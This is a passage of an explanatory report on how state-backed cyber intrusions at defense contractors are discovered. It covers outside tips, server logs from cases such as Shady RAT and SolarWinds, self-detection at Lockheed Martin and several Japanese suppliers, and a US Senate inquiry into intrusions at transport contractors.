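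The unit kept in contact with Kaspersky because its head considered the company "essential": the service lacked the expertise and resources to recognize hacking on its own. Kaspersky had documented Tavdig, the scouting tool found at RUAG. An external review found that the unit had earned a high reputation among foreign services between 2015 and 2020. The contacts that helped the unit detect hackers may have been the same ones that made its partners nervous. No public evidence connects the affair to the RUAG tip.

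Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of the German foreign intelligence service, told SRF that cooperation in such cases often continues formally while the partners stop sharing anything of value. A contractor would find this hard to notice, because the meetings and routine lists of indicators would continue and only the report naming the company would be missing.

Both conditions affect the chance of a warning, as a rough calculation shows. If an intruder uses 12 servers, as in the RUAG case, and a foreign service can see the traffic of one such server in twenty, the service has a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 12. Five such services, watching independently, have a 95% chance between them. If each passes on only half of its sightings, the chance that the victim's government hears of any falls to 78%. The real figures would be lower, because friendly services tend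 to watch the same groups in the same places, and seeing a server doesn't always reveal the victims.

Outside reports can also be wrong. GPK-N later investigated a television report that hackers had broken into RUAG International in the spring of 2021. It found no firm evidence of a break-in, but the checks that the company had immediately ordered revealed serious security flaws.

Sharing tips between countries works best against groups that reuse their tools. GovCERT.ch argues that it makes attackers work harder, since one discovery can expose them in every country where they are active. They then have to choose fewer targets or use different programs and servers for each. The operators of BRICKSTORM already seem to use different server domains for each target. An agency that finds such a group in its own country has no server address to share that would identify the next victim abroad,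 and can at best describe how the group behaves.

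## Intrusions found while investigating someone else's

An investigation at one victim can uncover break-ins at others because intruders usually reuse something from earlier attacks. They may collect data from many firms on one server, infect them all with the same malware, or reach them through a shared supplier. They also use what they steal from one company to attack another, as in 2011, when a theft from the security company RSA preceded an intrusion at Lockheed Martin. The investigators who find the connection often work for private security companies, which have no authority over a contractor and may never have dealt with it before.

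### From one infected machine to a list of victims

Investigators usually start with malware on the first victim's machine and the address of the command-and-control server it contacts. Blocking that address helps the first victim, but to find others, investigators need to see the server, for instance with help from the company that rents it out or from the owner of a hacked website used as the server. They can then identify other victims from its record of the machines that connected to it.

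A security company that can't access the server the intruders used can search its other customers' networks for the same address or malware. This misses victims that aren't its customers, which the server's records would also cover.

### The firms behind Iron Dome

Cyber Engineering Services (CyberESI), a security company in Maryland, found that hackers had taken documents from three Israeli companies that built the Iron Dome missile defense system, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2014). CyberESI had tapped into the infrastructure the hackers used to communicate and recovered some of the stolen files there.

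| Firm | Known period | What CyberESI found |
|---|---|---|
| Elisra | October 2011 to July 2012, with interruptions | The hackers copied emails of the chief executive, the technology chief and several vice presidents |
| Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) | From April 16, 2012, for about four months | More than 700 stolen files, 762 MB in total |
| Rafael | No separate dates; the whole campaign ran from October 10, 2011 to August 13, 2012 | A large loss of data, with no separate figure |

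It is not public how CyberESI got into the hackers' infrastructure, or whether a break-in at another victim led it there. The case is therefore better evidence of what investigators can see from inside that infrastructure than of how they get in.

CyberESI attributed the thefts to the Comment Crew, also known as APT1. Mandiant found that this Chinese military group stayed in its victims' networks for 356 days on average. The hackers' known time in IAI's network was at most 119 days. They may have stayed longer, because August 13 could be the last day CyberESI could watch them rather than the day they left or IAI removed them. It is not public when anyone first noticed the break-ins, so none of these periods can be treated as a dwell time.

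CyberESI thought the 762 MB was probably a small part of what IAI had lost, but it had the files themselves. The Swiss investigators at RUAG, by contrast, knew how much data had left but not what was in it. Joseph Drissel, CyberESI's founder, said many of the documents carried US export-control markings. One was a 900-page description of the Arrow 3 missile. Drissel said most of the missile's technology came from Boeing and other US contractors. Those companies could not have noticed this theft on their own networks, because it took place on IAI's.

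Drissel said CyberESI had alerted the victims and the US government at the time and heard nothing back from either. In 2014, Elisra and Rafael did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions. A spokesperson for IAI called the matter "old news" but could not point to any earlier coverage. The spokesperson wrote that IAI had reported the incident to the appropriate authorities and taken corrective action. The company declined to say whether it had warned its American partners.

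Drissel and IAI could both be right. IAI may have acted on CyberESI's alert without replying, or it may have already known about the break-in. If it already knew, CyberESI's discovery didn't help it, and how IAI first found out is still unknown.

Michael Assante, a specialist at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told KrebsOnSecurity that wider notification by companies like CyberESI would be welcome, but that such notice typically comes after the sensitive data is gone.

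### Thirteen contractors in one server's log

McAfee, a US security company, found a much longer list of victims on a single server. VentureBeat's *Black Hat's spotlight falls on McAfee's Dmitri Alperovitch for uncovering cyber spying*, citing Vanity Fair, reports that a McAfee customer in the defense industry found an intruder in its network in 2009. McAfee identified and blocked the command-and-control server. Dmitri Alperovitch, who led the company's threat research, did not discover until March 2011 that the server also held logs of the attacks.

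In *Revealed*, a report that McAfee published in August 2011, Alperovitch described a campaign he called Operation Shady RAT, after the common abbreviation for "remote access tool". McAfee identified 71 victims from logs that began in mid-2006, including 12 US defense contractors and one British one. The intruders' interest in Olympic committees and the United Nations suggested that a government was behind the campaign, though Alperovitch did not name one.

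The infected machines fetched a web page from the server and read commands the intruders had hidden in the page's code as encrypted comments. This traffic could look like web browsing from inside the victim's network, but it left a record on the server of when each victim's machines had contacted it.

| Year of first recorded compromise | Contractors | Duration of each, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4 | 21, 20, 7, 7 |
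| 2008 | 3 | 16, 9, 2 |
| 2009 | 6 | 12, 11, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The intrusions at the 13 contractors lasted from less than a month (which the table counts as 1) to 21 months, with a median of 7 months and a mean of almost 9. The longest intrusion among all 71 victims lasted 28 months, at the Olympic committee of an Asian country.

These figures measure the intruders' activity better than the victims' own logs could. A contractor that kept its logs for only a short time would have seen just the end of a 21-month stay, while the intruders' own server held almost five years of records. Because all the dates came from that server, McAfee could compare 71 organizations without relying on each one's equipment and habits.

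Such a list can also include victims that never noticed anything, which ordinary dwell-time statistics leave out.

The Shady RAT durations are not dwell times, however, because a server log doesn't record when a victim noticed the intruder. Contact with the server may have stopped because the victim removed the malware or because the intruders had what they wanted. Alperovitch warned that the shortest cases might be quick thefts rather than successes by the victim's security team, and that some gaps in the record probably came from incomplete logging.

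A victim also disappears from the log if the intruders move it to another server. Alperovitch thought this had happened on a large scale. The number of victims with recorded activity fell from 38 in 2009 to 17 in 2010 and 9 in 2011, probably because defenders had learned to recognize the malware and the intruders had switched to new programs and servers. The average duration for contractors fell from about 14 months for break-ins that began in 2007 to 5.5 months for those that began in 2009. Contractors may have been getting faster at removing intruders, but a move to other servers would have produced the same decline.

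Some victims may have come close to discovering the intrusion. McAfee's antivirus software had detected versions of the malware for years under generic names. Alperovitch believed most victims had cleaned up these infections by 2011, but he did not know whether they had realized how serious the intrusion was or just cleaned one machine and moved on.

McAfee discovered the logs too late to help the contractors stop the intrusions recorded in them. The last recorded activity at any of the 13 contractors ended around May 2010, about ten months earlier. If McAfee had looked for the logs when it first identified the server in 2009, it might have been able to warn a few of the contractors while the intruders were still in their networks.

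Identifying victims from the addresses was also difficult. According to CIO's *McAfee gets defensive*, Alperovitch told reporters that some addresses clearly belonged to an organization's firewall. For many other victims, the logs didn't contain enough information to identify them. After working with the South Korean government, McAfee also concluded that a Korean government agency it had considered a victim probably wasn't one.

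McAfee tried to reach the victims it could identify. At the press conference, reporters asked whether it was using the logs to win customers, and Alperovitch denied it. A contractor that gets a call from a security company it doesn't know may well suspect the same thing, which could explain some of the silence CyberESI met.

### SolarWinds and the second phone

In late November 2020, staff at the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, looked into an alert about an employee's account. Someone had registered a second phone to receive the account's login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two congressional committees that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. The staff checked anyway and learned that the employee had not registered the second phone.

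The intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months by then, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. FireEye detected the intrusion itself. More than 100 employees worked on the case, and the company announced the break-in on December 8, though it still didn't know how the intruders had got in.

After exhausting nearly every other lead, the investigators took apart the software on one of their own servers. It was Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) quotes Charles Carmakal of Mandiant as saying they had looked through 50,000 lines of code. They found a back door in Orion's official updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published indicators of compromise the next day so that any Orion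 customer could check its own network.

The Washington Times (2021) reported that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies, and that up to 18,000 other organizations might have been exposed. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that neither the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity program nor anyone else had detected the campaign before FireEye did. According to Mandia, the victims did not know they had been hacked until law enforcement or a business partner told them. He said most were government, consulting, technology or telecommunications organizations, so the case provides little evidence of how long these intruders stayed in defense firms.

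Mandia testified that the hackers had tailored their methods to each victim and combined techniques that neither FireEye nor its partners had seen before. FireEye keeps a catalog of traces from 17 years of investigations, but it is of limited use against new methods. The hackers had entered all the victims' systems the same way, and FireEye discovered how only because it kept investigating the point of entry after it knew what they had taken.

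Many investigators never answer that question. RUAG had lost the logs from the early period, and QinetiQ gave its first investigator four days. An investigator who only removes the malware may fix one company's problem without learning that a supplier is passing it on to other customers.

FireEye, working with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy, used a kill switch in the SolarWinds back door to stop it from working. This made the back door much harder to exploit but did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a network, so each victim still needed its own investigation.

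### The emails behind the C-17 thefts

The list of victims in the criminal case over Boeing's C-17 military transport aircraft came from the thieves' own emails. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman with a home in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted conspiring from October 2008 to May 2014 with two people in China, whom prosecutors identified as military officers.

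One of the officers broke into companies and emailed Su lists of the files he found. Su marked the ones worth stealing. In January 2010, for example, Su highlighted 146 files and folders in a 1,467-page list, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016).

An FBI agent compared one of the C-17 lists with Boeing's computers and found that they matched in detail, according to The Register's *FBI* (2014). Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016) cites an email that dates the first entry into Boeing's network to January 2010 and mentions the network's intrusion detection systems. Investigators therefore had the intruders' own date for the break-in rather than only the oldest surviving trace of it.

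How the thefts were discovered is not public. Prosecutors did not explain in their 2016 filing what started the case. Sciutto (2019), in *The Shadow War*, writes that the group had access to Boeing's network for three years before the intrusion was discovered, which would put the discovery in early 2013, but he doesn't say who discovered it. He also writes that FBI analysts traced the group through servers in several countries to Su. The investigation may therefore have started at one victim and spread to the rest, but it could equally have begun with a tip or an intercepted email.

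Boeing denied that anyone had successfully compromised its networks, according to SC Magazine's *The long and winding road*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the matching file list and Su's guilty plea.

The emails led the FBI to documents stolen from other companies. On July 9, 2014, less than two weeks after Su's arrest, agents showed an engineer at Lockheed Martin a partly translated flight test plan for the F-35 fighter, which Su had emailed in May 2012. Eight days later they showed an engineer at the contractor Exelis pictures of a presentation about a missile launcher for the F-22. One of the hackers had emailed those pictures in April 2010, more than four years earlier. Either company may already have known of a theft.

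Even when the FBI had the stolen documents, it could not always tell whose network they had come from, because contractors share documents with partners and suppliers. The Lockheed Martin engineer recognized his own text in the flight test plan, but the copy had a different team logo and pictures of a test aircraft that had not existed when he finished the plan in 2001. The thieves had evidently taken a later version, possibly from another company's server.

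The FBI also needed help to approach the victims. It doesn't have easy access to defense contractors, Kidwell explains in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history by the Air Force Office of Special Investigations. The Air Force agents had that access, and they went from one contractor and program office to the next to collect evidence of what the group had stolen and what it was worth.

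### The Dutch police break-in

In September 2024, hackers broke into a Dutch police system and took officers' contact details (about 63,000 officers, according to Polskie Radio). The two Dutch intelligence services investigated and concluded that the hackers were a previously unidentified Russian group, which they named Laundry Bear.

The group had gone unnoticed until the police break-in, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hackers Broke Into Police and NATO Networks, Dutch Intel Says* (2025). The investigation showed that it had been active against Western governments and other institutions since at least 2024. It had also spied on companies whose advanced technology Russia has trouble buying because of sanctions. Odessa Journal's *Defense production and weapons for Ukraine* lists defense contractors among the group's targets.

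The two services had already informed the other Dutch organizations known to be affected when they published their findings on May 27, 2025, according to *Onbekende Russische groep achter hacks Nederlandse doelen* (2025) by the AIVD, the civilian service. When they gave these warnings, how many went to defense firms, and how long the hackers had been inside any of them has not been made public. The announcement came about eight months after the police break-in, but a company may have been warned well before the announcement.

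The July 2026 intrusion by Russian hackers at the shipbuilder may be another example. A description of their back door was published that August, but it is not public whether it led Symantec to the intrusion.

### How much depends on reuse and luck

Suppose an intruder spends a year inside 71 organizations, and each has a 3% chance of noticing during that year. If the intruder uses separate servers and tools for each victim, the chance that a given victim's break-in comes to light is 3%. If the intruder uses one server for all of them, and the first discovery exposes every break-in, that chance rises to 1 − 0.97^71, or about 88%.

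That assumes investigators always obtain the server's records and can identify everyone in them. If they manage this after only one discovery in ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.97 × 0.997^70, or about 21%. This is still seven times the chance that a victim finds the intrusion itself, but most victims would not learn of it. The calculation also treats the organizations as independent, although many use the same security products and so miss the same things.

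Whether investigators get the records depends a good deal on luck. In iTnews' *McAfee says nothing shady about Shady RAT*, Hon Lau, a researcher at another security company who criticized McAfee's report, pointed out that the Shady RAT intruders had made errors in configuring their servers. Even so, McAfee had known about the server since 2009 before it found the logs. Those logs may not have covered the whole campaign. eWeek's *Huge Shady RAT Cyber-Attack Likely Targeted 'Thousands' More Victims* reports that Alperovitch thought there were probably other servers and that there were thousands of targets in total.

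Su Bin's partners boasted of using a "prodigious quantity of tools, routes and servers". They sent stolen data through temporary servers in third countries to Hong Kong or Macao, where someone collected it and carried it into mainland China by hand, according to The Daily Beast's *The Chinese Businessman Who Conned U.S. Defense Contractors*. But they discussed their targets, file lists and results by email for years, and those emails gave the FBI much of what it showed the engineers.

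An intruder can avoid most of this exposure by using a new server, new malware and a new way in for each victim. The BRICKSTORM groups already seem to keep their server domains separate. The extra work is a much bigger burden for a group that wants data from dozens of organizations than for one targeting a single contractor.

Nobody knows how many intrusions escape detection this way. Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, told Sciutto that the bureau's cyber division knew of perhaps 10% or less of the intrusions like Su's, but this is one official's guess. Cases discovered through another victim are, almost by definition, the work of intruders who reused something, so they are a poor guide to how long more careful intruders stay undetected.

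## Intrusions the firm found itself

Some contractors find skilled intruders themselves, and a few have published enough detail to show how. In the best-known case, Lockheed Martin says it caught a 2011 intrusion almost at once. Three large Japanese suppliers also found their own intruders, but only after the intruders had been inside for months.

### Lockheed Martin and the stolen RSA data

Lockheed Martin's employees used SecurID tokens, small devices from the security company RSA, to log in remotely. A token displays a code that changes about once a minute. It calculates the code from a secret number, and the employer's server uses the same number to check the code. Anyone who obtains that number can calculate the code without the token. In March 2011 hackers broke into RSA and stole data related to SecurID.

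On May 21, 2011, Lockheed Martin detected what it called a "significant and tenacious attack" on its network. A week later, Lockheed Martin (2011) wrote that its security team had noticed the attack "almost immediately" and that customer, program and employee data were safe. It was still working to restore employees' access to the network.

RSA later confirmed that the intruders had used data stolen from it, which at first was only an informed guess. SecureIDNews' *Lockheed Martin attack linked to SecureID?* (2011) reported that the hackers might have copied employees' tokens. Technology Decisions' *Lockheed Martin breach linked to RSA SecureID attack* (2011) quotes NSS Labs, a security advisory firm, as believing that the same hackers attacked RSA and Lockheed Martin. Whether they did is a separate question, because one group could have used data that another stole.

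Little independent evidence confirms how quickly Lockheed Martin reacted. Associated Press' *Lockheed Martin hit by cyber attack* (2011) reports that the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon were helping the company work out how far the attack had spread, but neither they nor the company gave specifics. White House spokesman Jay Carney said he understood the damage to be fairly minimal. SecurityWeek notes that the technology blogger Robert Cringely had written about an incident at a "very large U.S. defense contractor" three days before the company's statement. Cringely's post supports the date of the disruption but not the claim of early detection.

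The company also didn't say when the intruders first logged in. Its description of the response would fit even if they had entered on May 14 and gone unnoticed until May 21. The case is good evidence that a contractor noticed intruders before anyone outside told it to look, but it doesn't show how long they had been inside.

### Three emails in March 2009

Lockheed Martin's security team had already published a detailed account of how it tracked intruders. In their paper on the kill chain, Hutchins and colleagues recommend reconstructing all seven stages of every attempt, including those the intruder never reached. If staff block a malicious email, they still analyze the attachment to find out which flaw it would have exploited, which program it would have installed and which server that program would have contacted. They can search for each of these indicators next time. After several attempts,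 analysts can also see which features the intruder rarely changes and concentrate on those.

The paper illustrates this with three emails that Lockheed Martin received within three weeks.

| Feature | March 3 | March 4 | March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Aerospace institute's committees | Missile defense conference | Celebrities without makeup |
| Sender's email address | First address | Same | New |
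| Internet address the sender used | First address | New | Same as on March 4 |
| Flaw exploited | PDF flaw, known but not yet fixed | Same | PowerPoint flaw, unknown to Microsoft |
| Encryption of the hidden files | Simple method, first key | Same | Same method, new key |
| Installer and back door | First version | Same | Same |
| Command-and-control server | First server | Same | Same |

The first email went to only five people, all of whom had received similar ones before. The attachment contained two hidden files. One installed the back door, and the other was a harmless document that would open so that the employee noticed nothing. This document was an exact copy of one on the institute's website, so the analysts could tell that the intruder had done research there. Adobe didn't fix the PDF flaw until March 10, so keeping its software up to date would not have protected Lockheed Martin.

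The second email had enough in common with the first for the staff to block it. They also learned the second internet address from it.

The third email looked unrelated because it had a different sender, different recipients and a frivolous subject. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft acknowledged ten days later and fixed on May 12, so a search for known flaws would have missed it. But the sender had connected from the address in the second email, and the attachment contained the same back door. The staff recognized the overlap and stopped the attack at delivery. The new encryption key made little difference, since an 8-bit key has only 256 possible values.

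The analysts had learned the repeated internet address from an email they had already blocked. If they had deleted that email without analyzing it, they would have had one less way to recognize the third email.

Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. Their argument is strong when an intruder keeps coming back. If the intruder has an 80% chance of changing each of six features, at least one feature will still repeat in 74% of new attempts (1 − 0.8^6). But the repetition only helps a defender who has seen the intruder's earlier attempts or heard about them from someone who has. Hutchins and his two coauthors worked for Lockheed Martin, chose the example themselves, and don't report how many other attempts got through.

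The method is also harder to apply to an attack like the one in 2011. An intruder with a working login code may not need a malicious email, a software flaw or a back door, so most of the features in the table would be missing. Analysts would have to recognize the attack by what the intruder does after logging in. Lockheed Martin did not mention the kill chain in its 2011 statement.

### Three Japanese suppliers

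The Japanese cases have better dates. NEC makes electronics and computer systems, Mitsubishi Electric makes electrical equipment, and Kawasaki Heavy Industries builds aircraft and submarines. All three supply Japan's defense ministry.

| | NEC | Mitsubishi Electric | Kawasaki Heavy Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known access | After December 2016, or possibly around 2014 | March 18, 2019 in China, April 3 in Japan | September 2019 at the latest |
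| First suspicion | June 2017 | June 28, 2019 | June 11, 2020 |
| What triggered it | A search for traffic patterns from a security company's report | An antivirus alert about unusual behavior | A system audit |
| Confirmation | June 2017; files identified in July 2018 | July 8, 2019 | June 11, 2020 |
| Public disclosure | January 31, 2020 | January 20, 2020 | December 28, 2020 |
| From suspicion to disclosure | About 31 months | 206 days | 200 days |

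None of these firms found its intruder quickly. Mitsubishi Electric took 102 days, close to the 122-day median for espionage in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and Kawasaki took more than eight months. NEC took at most about six months if the intruders entered after December 2016, but around three years if they entered in 2014.

It is also uncertain whether states were behind all three. The Council on Foreign Relations (2020) lists the China-linked group Bronze Butler as the suspect at Mitsubishi Electric. The Japanese press also reported suspicions that Chinese-linked hackers were behind the NEC intrusion. Kawasaki did not name a culprit.

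#### Mitsubishi Electric: one alert and 245,000 machines

The fullest account is Mitsubishi Electric's third public report, *不正アクセスによる個人情報と企業機密の流出可能性について（第 3 報）* (2020). The intruders first exploited an unknown flaw in a server that managed the antivirus software at a site in China. They then used the server's update function to spread to the computers it managed. Two weeks later they did the same to a server in Japan. Their malware ran in memory using PowerShell, which is built into Windows, so a file scanner had little to find.

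On June 28, antivirus software on a computer in Japan flagged unusual behavior. Ten days later, staff established that a file with a web browser's name was really PowerShell. They then searched the company's inventory system, which covered about 245,000 computers and servers, for other renamed copies and found several. By July 17 they had blocked every malicious connection they knew of. They eventually suspected infections on 132 machines.

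Much of this success came from the second step. QinetiQ had treated the Navy's first warning as a problem with two laptops. Mitsubishi Electric searched its whole network within twelve days of the first alert, which it could do because it had a single inventory of its machines. The first step probably involved some luck, however. The company later planned to put behavior detection on all its computers, which suggests that some didn't have it in 2019.

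IPA's *情報セキュリティ白書2020* (2020), the yearly security review by a Japanese government agency, appears to describe the same case without naming the company. In this account, based on press reports, the first sign was a suspicious file on a research laboratory's server. The intruders targeted managers' computers, which had access to more files, and gathered the data on one machine before sending it out.

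Mitsubishi Electric took much longer to learn what the intruders might have taken than to find them. In January 2020 the company said the intruders had not obtained sensitive information about defense contracts, according to Security Affairs, which also reports that they had deleted activity logs. On February 7, staff preparing a report for the defense ministry discovered that the files the intruders could have accessed included "caution information", material the ministry had asked the company to protect. The company had received this material on paper and should have kept it that way, in a dedicated room. Mitsubishi Electric's *不正アクセスによる個人情報と企業機密の流出可能性について（第 4 報）* (2021) acknowledges that the ministry reprimanded the company over three such items in December 2021.

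#### Kawasaki: a connection that should not have existed

On June 11, 2020, an internal audit at Kawasaki Heavy Industries found a connection that should not have existed from the company's office in Thailand to a server in Japan. The company cut the link between the two countries the same day. *Concerning Unauthorized Access to Kawasaki Group* (Kawasaki Heavy Industries, 2020) reports that the company found further unauthorized access from offices in Indonesia and the Philippines on June 24 and from the United States on July 8.

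The intruders had stolen an administrator's name and password, and the intrusion began no later than September 2019, according to Israel Defense's *Japanese defense contractor hacked, raising concern that data was stolen*. The Daily Swig's *Japanese conglomerate confirms possible leak of sensitive information* attributes the same date to local media.

Kawasaki wrote that the technology used "did not leave a trace". This can't be literally true, because the audit found a connection, but it may mean that the intruders left no malware or useful logs. An audit can work in such a case because the auditor only has to compare the connections that exist with the ones that should, without knowing anything about the intruder. But audits are only occasional, so an intruder who arrives just after one can go undetected until the next.

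Kawasaki took far longer to clean up the intrusion than to discover it. From August to November, it checked about 29,000 computers in Japan and abroad, and it did not restore the severed links until November 30. It still could not determine what had been stolen, only that "information of unknown content" might have leaked.

### When an outside hint starts the search

NEC's system for detecting unknown malware missed the first intrusion. According to the company's press release, quoted by Balaji in *NEC Corporation Hacked*, NEC checked its network in June 2017 for traffic patterns from a security company's threat report and found that some of its computers were making unauthorized connections.

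SecurityWeek's *Japanese Electronics Giant NEC Discloses Old Data Breach* gives a different account, in which a security company that NEC had hired revealed the connections in a July 2017 report. Security Affairs also says the security company informed NEC. The case counts as internal detection if NEC used a general report to search its own network, but as external notification if the security company told NEC that its computers were making suspicious connections. NEC's own wording supports internal detection and is the better source for what its staff did.

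One practical rule is to count a discovery as external only if the outsider knew that this particular firm had an intruder. Under that rule, the tip about RUAG was external, but a firm that found the SolarWinds back door by searching for it after FireEye published its indicators made an internal discovery, even though it probably wouldn't have searched otherwise. Mandiant's clients found 52% of cases themselves in 2025, and that figure may include discoveries of this kind.

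Calling NEC's intrusion self-detected is misleading for a firm that wants to know how well it could do alone. NEC's own system missed the intruders, and the company found them only after someone else had studied and described similar attacks. The case is better evidence for sharing indicators than for unaided monitoring. At RUAG, by contrast, the Swiss government had shared indicators for years without any discovery.

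Lockheed Martin also had some warning, because RSA announced its own break-in in March 2011, two months before the attack. That gave any company using RSA's SecurID tokens reason to watch its remote logins more closely. Lockheed Martin did not say whether it had done so. It tightened its remote access after the attack, according to IAPP's *Military Contractor Investigating Breach* (2011).

The hint gave NEC a starting point but did not show how much the intruders had accessed. The connections were encrypted, and NEC could decrypt them only because it had recorded the traffic. It did so in July 2018 and learned that the intruders had opened 27,445 files on a server its defense business used. NEC said it had not confirmed any leak, which is a weaker claim than SecurityWeek's summary that the investigation showed no information had leaked.

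The start date is also in doubt. The Japan Times (2020) reports that the unauthorized access lasted "several years through 2018", which doesn't fit well with a start after December 2016. Toshio Nawa, a security expert who briefed a Japanese Cabinet Office committee in November 2020, put the first intrusion at an NEC subsidiary around 2014, citing a newspaper report. The 2014 and 2016 dates could refer to different parts of the company.

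### What the firms had in common

Lockheed Martin and Mitsubishi Electric had permanent intrusion response teams, and Kawasaki had staff who audited its systems. All the firms in these cases were large, and Lockheed Martin employed about 126,000 people in 2011. A subcontractor with one IT employee, like the Australian firm that lost F-35 data, can't copy much of this, but it could have someone check its list of network connections once a month.

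The firms also followed up on small signs. A renamed program or an odd connection from Thailand could easily have been harmless, but the staff checked anyway, as FireEye's did with the second phone. They then used an inventory or stored traffic to search beyond the machine where they had found the first sign.

At the Japanese firms, the intruders reached headquarters through foreign offices or, if Nawa's account of NEC is right, a subsidiary. Nawa concluded that the corporate groups had no system for detecting unusual activity between their companies' networks. Mitsubishi Electric later planned to monitor traffic between its regions and sites in real time.

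Good logs can help a firm respond much faster once an intruder reaches an important server. On May 7, 2020, staff at the Japanese telecom company NTT Communications saw in a log that somebody was remotely operating the server that controls its Windows accounts. They shut down the machine the intruder was working through the same day, and the company disclosed the intrusion three weeks later. But the intruders may already have obtained information about communication networks of Japan's armed forces, according to Cybersecurity Help. Nawa traced their entry to a site in Singapore, so staff noticed them only after they had worked their way to the central server.

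### Which discoveries become public

Firms have more reason to publicize quick catches than slow ones, because quick catches make them look competent, but most quick catches are too dull to announce. Outsiders know about the three emails of March 2009 only because three employees wrote a paper about them. Dwell-time statistics also leave out such cases, because the intruder never got in.

The slow Japanese cases became public for other reasons. NEC and Mitsubishi Electric disclosed theirs only after newspapers had reported them, according to Security Affairs. On January 31, 2020, defense minister Taro Kono said that hackers had broken into four defense suppliers between 2016 and 2019, two of which he did not name. Paganini (2020), in *Japanese defense contractors Pasco and Kobe Steel disclose security breaches*, reports that those two, Kobe Steel and the satellite data company Pasco, came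 forward afterward. Both had found infected computers on their networks, and the ministry dated the intrusions to August 2016 at Kobe Steel and May 2018 at Pasco, according to The Japan Times (2020). The public therefore did not learn of Kobe Steel's case for up to three and a half years.

Like Mandiant's sample, the published cases therefore omit many of the quickest and slowest discoveries, and even a large set of them would not show what share of state intruders a contractor can expect to catch. An authority can fill part of this gap by questioning contractors directly. Such questioning showed, for instance, that three US transport contractors had found 32 intrusions between them.

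When a firm stays silent about an intrusion, it also helps the intruder keep using the same methods. Mitsubishi Electric told Japan's computer emergency response center about the unknown flaw on August 29, 2019, two months after its first alert. In October, the antivirus maker Trend Micro fixed the flaw that press reports link to the attack, and warned that hackers were already exploiting it. A faster report might have let other customers install a fix sooner, though Mitsubishi Electric first had to work out how the intruders had got in.

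Few self-detected intrusions from 2025 and 2026 have been made public so far. One was at IEH, a US supplier that discovered an intruder in an employee's mailbox on August 4, 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *IEH Discloses Phishing Incident Affecting Microsoft 365 Mailbox*, the intruder had posed as a possible business contact and sent a link to a fake Microsoft login page, where the employee entered a password. IEH removed rules the intruder had set up in the mailbox, which may have contained export-controlled military data. It is unclear whether a state was involved, since ordinary fraudsters break into mailboxes the same way.

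The three Japanese suppliers took between 200 days and 31 months to go public. At that pace, a contractor that noticed an intruder in the summer of 2026 might not disclose it until 2027 or later, so the small number of recent cases doesn't show that firms have stopped finding state intruders.

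## The Senate inquiry into transport contractors: who knew of which intrusions

In April 2013 the US Senate Armed Services Committee began asking contractors, investigators and a military command what each knew about the same group of firms, all of which worked for US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which moves American troops and supplies around the world. The committee adopted its findings in March 2014 and released an unclassified version that September as *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*. The report counted intrusions and traced who had heard of them, but did not measure how long the intruders went undetected.

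TRANSCOM depends heavily on private companies. Commercial airlines provide more than 90% of the military's capacity to move passengers and over a third of its capacity for bulk cargo. Many do little military work in peacetime but have promised aircraft for emergencies through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, and shipping companies have a similar agreement for vessels. An intruder in an airline's ordinary business network might therefore be able to disrupt a deployment without accessing a military computer.

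The committee asked 11 contractors (six airlines, three shipping companies and two technology firms) to list the intrusions they had in the first half of 2013. It also gave the FBI and three Pentagon agencies the names of 79 TRANSCOM contractors and subcontractors, and asked which intrusions from June 2012 through May 2013 they knew about. Then it checked how many of these intrusions TRANSCOM knew about.

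### What the contractors and the agencies knew

Eight of the 11 contractors knew of no intrusion, though the committee pointed out that they may have had intruders without noticing. The other three listed 32 intrusions. One technology firm listed 24, and a second technology firm and an airline listed four each. The FBI or the Defense Department linked 11 of the 32 to state intruders, all of them Chinese, and TRANSCOM knew of one of those 11.

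The two technology firms reported 28 intrusions, while the nine airlines and shipping companies reported four. Technology firms may attract more attacks, but they are probably also better at noticing them, and the counts can't separate the two explanations.

The FBI had warned 16 of the 79 companies about a total of 20 events. In some of these, the FBI thought a warning was justified but had not confirmed that anyone got in. It linked 15 of the events to China, at least nine of which were successful intrusions.

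| Who answered | Firms covered | Intrusions or events | Linked to state intruders | Of these, known to TRANSCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractors | 11 | 32 | 11 | 1 |
| FBI | 79 | 20 | 15, at least 9 successful | 1 |
| Air Force Office of Special Investigations | 79 | 13 of the FBI's 20 | 11 | 1 |
| Defense Security Service | 79 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| DC3 | 9 of the 79 | 10 | 8 probable, 2 suspected | 1 |

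The Defense Security Service oversaw companies that handle classified information. DC3's row covers fewer firms because only nine of the 79 belonged to its voluntary exchange.

The committee concluded that state intruders had broken into TRANSCOM's contractors at least 20 times and that TRANSCOM knew of two of the intrusions, though the report's introduction says it knew of only one. The 20 appear to be the contractors' count of 11 plus the FBI's count of nine.

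### Why so few cases reached TRANSCOM

In October 2010 TRANSCOM began adding a clause to its technology contracts that required companies to report certain intrusions, and two years later it extended the clause to transport contracts. More than 80 companies were subject to the clause. By August 2013 they had sent TRANSCOM two reports, one from a shipping company and one from an airline. Both companies told the committee they had sent their reports even though they hadn't thought the clause required them to.

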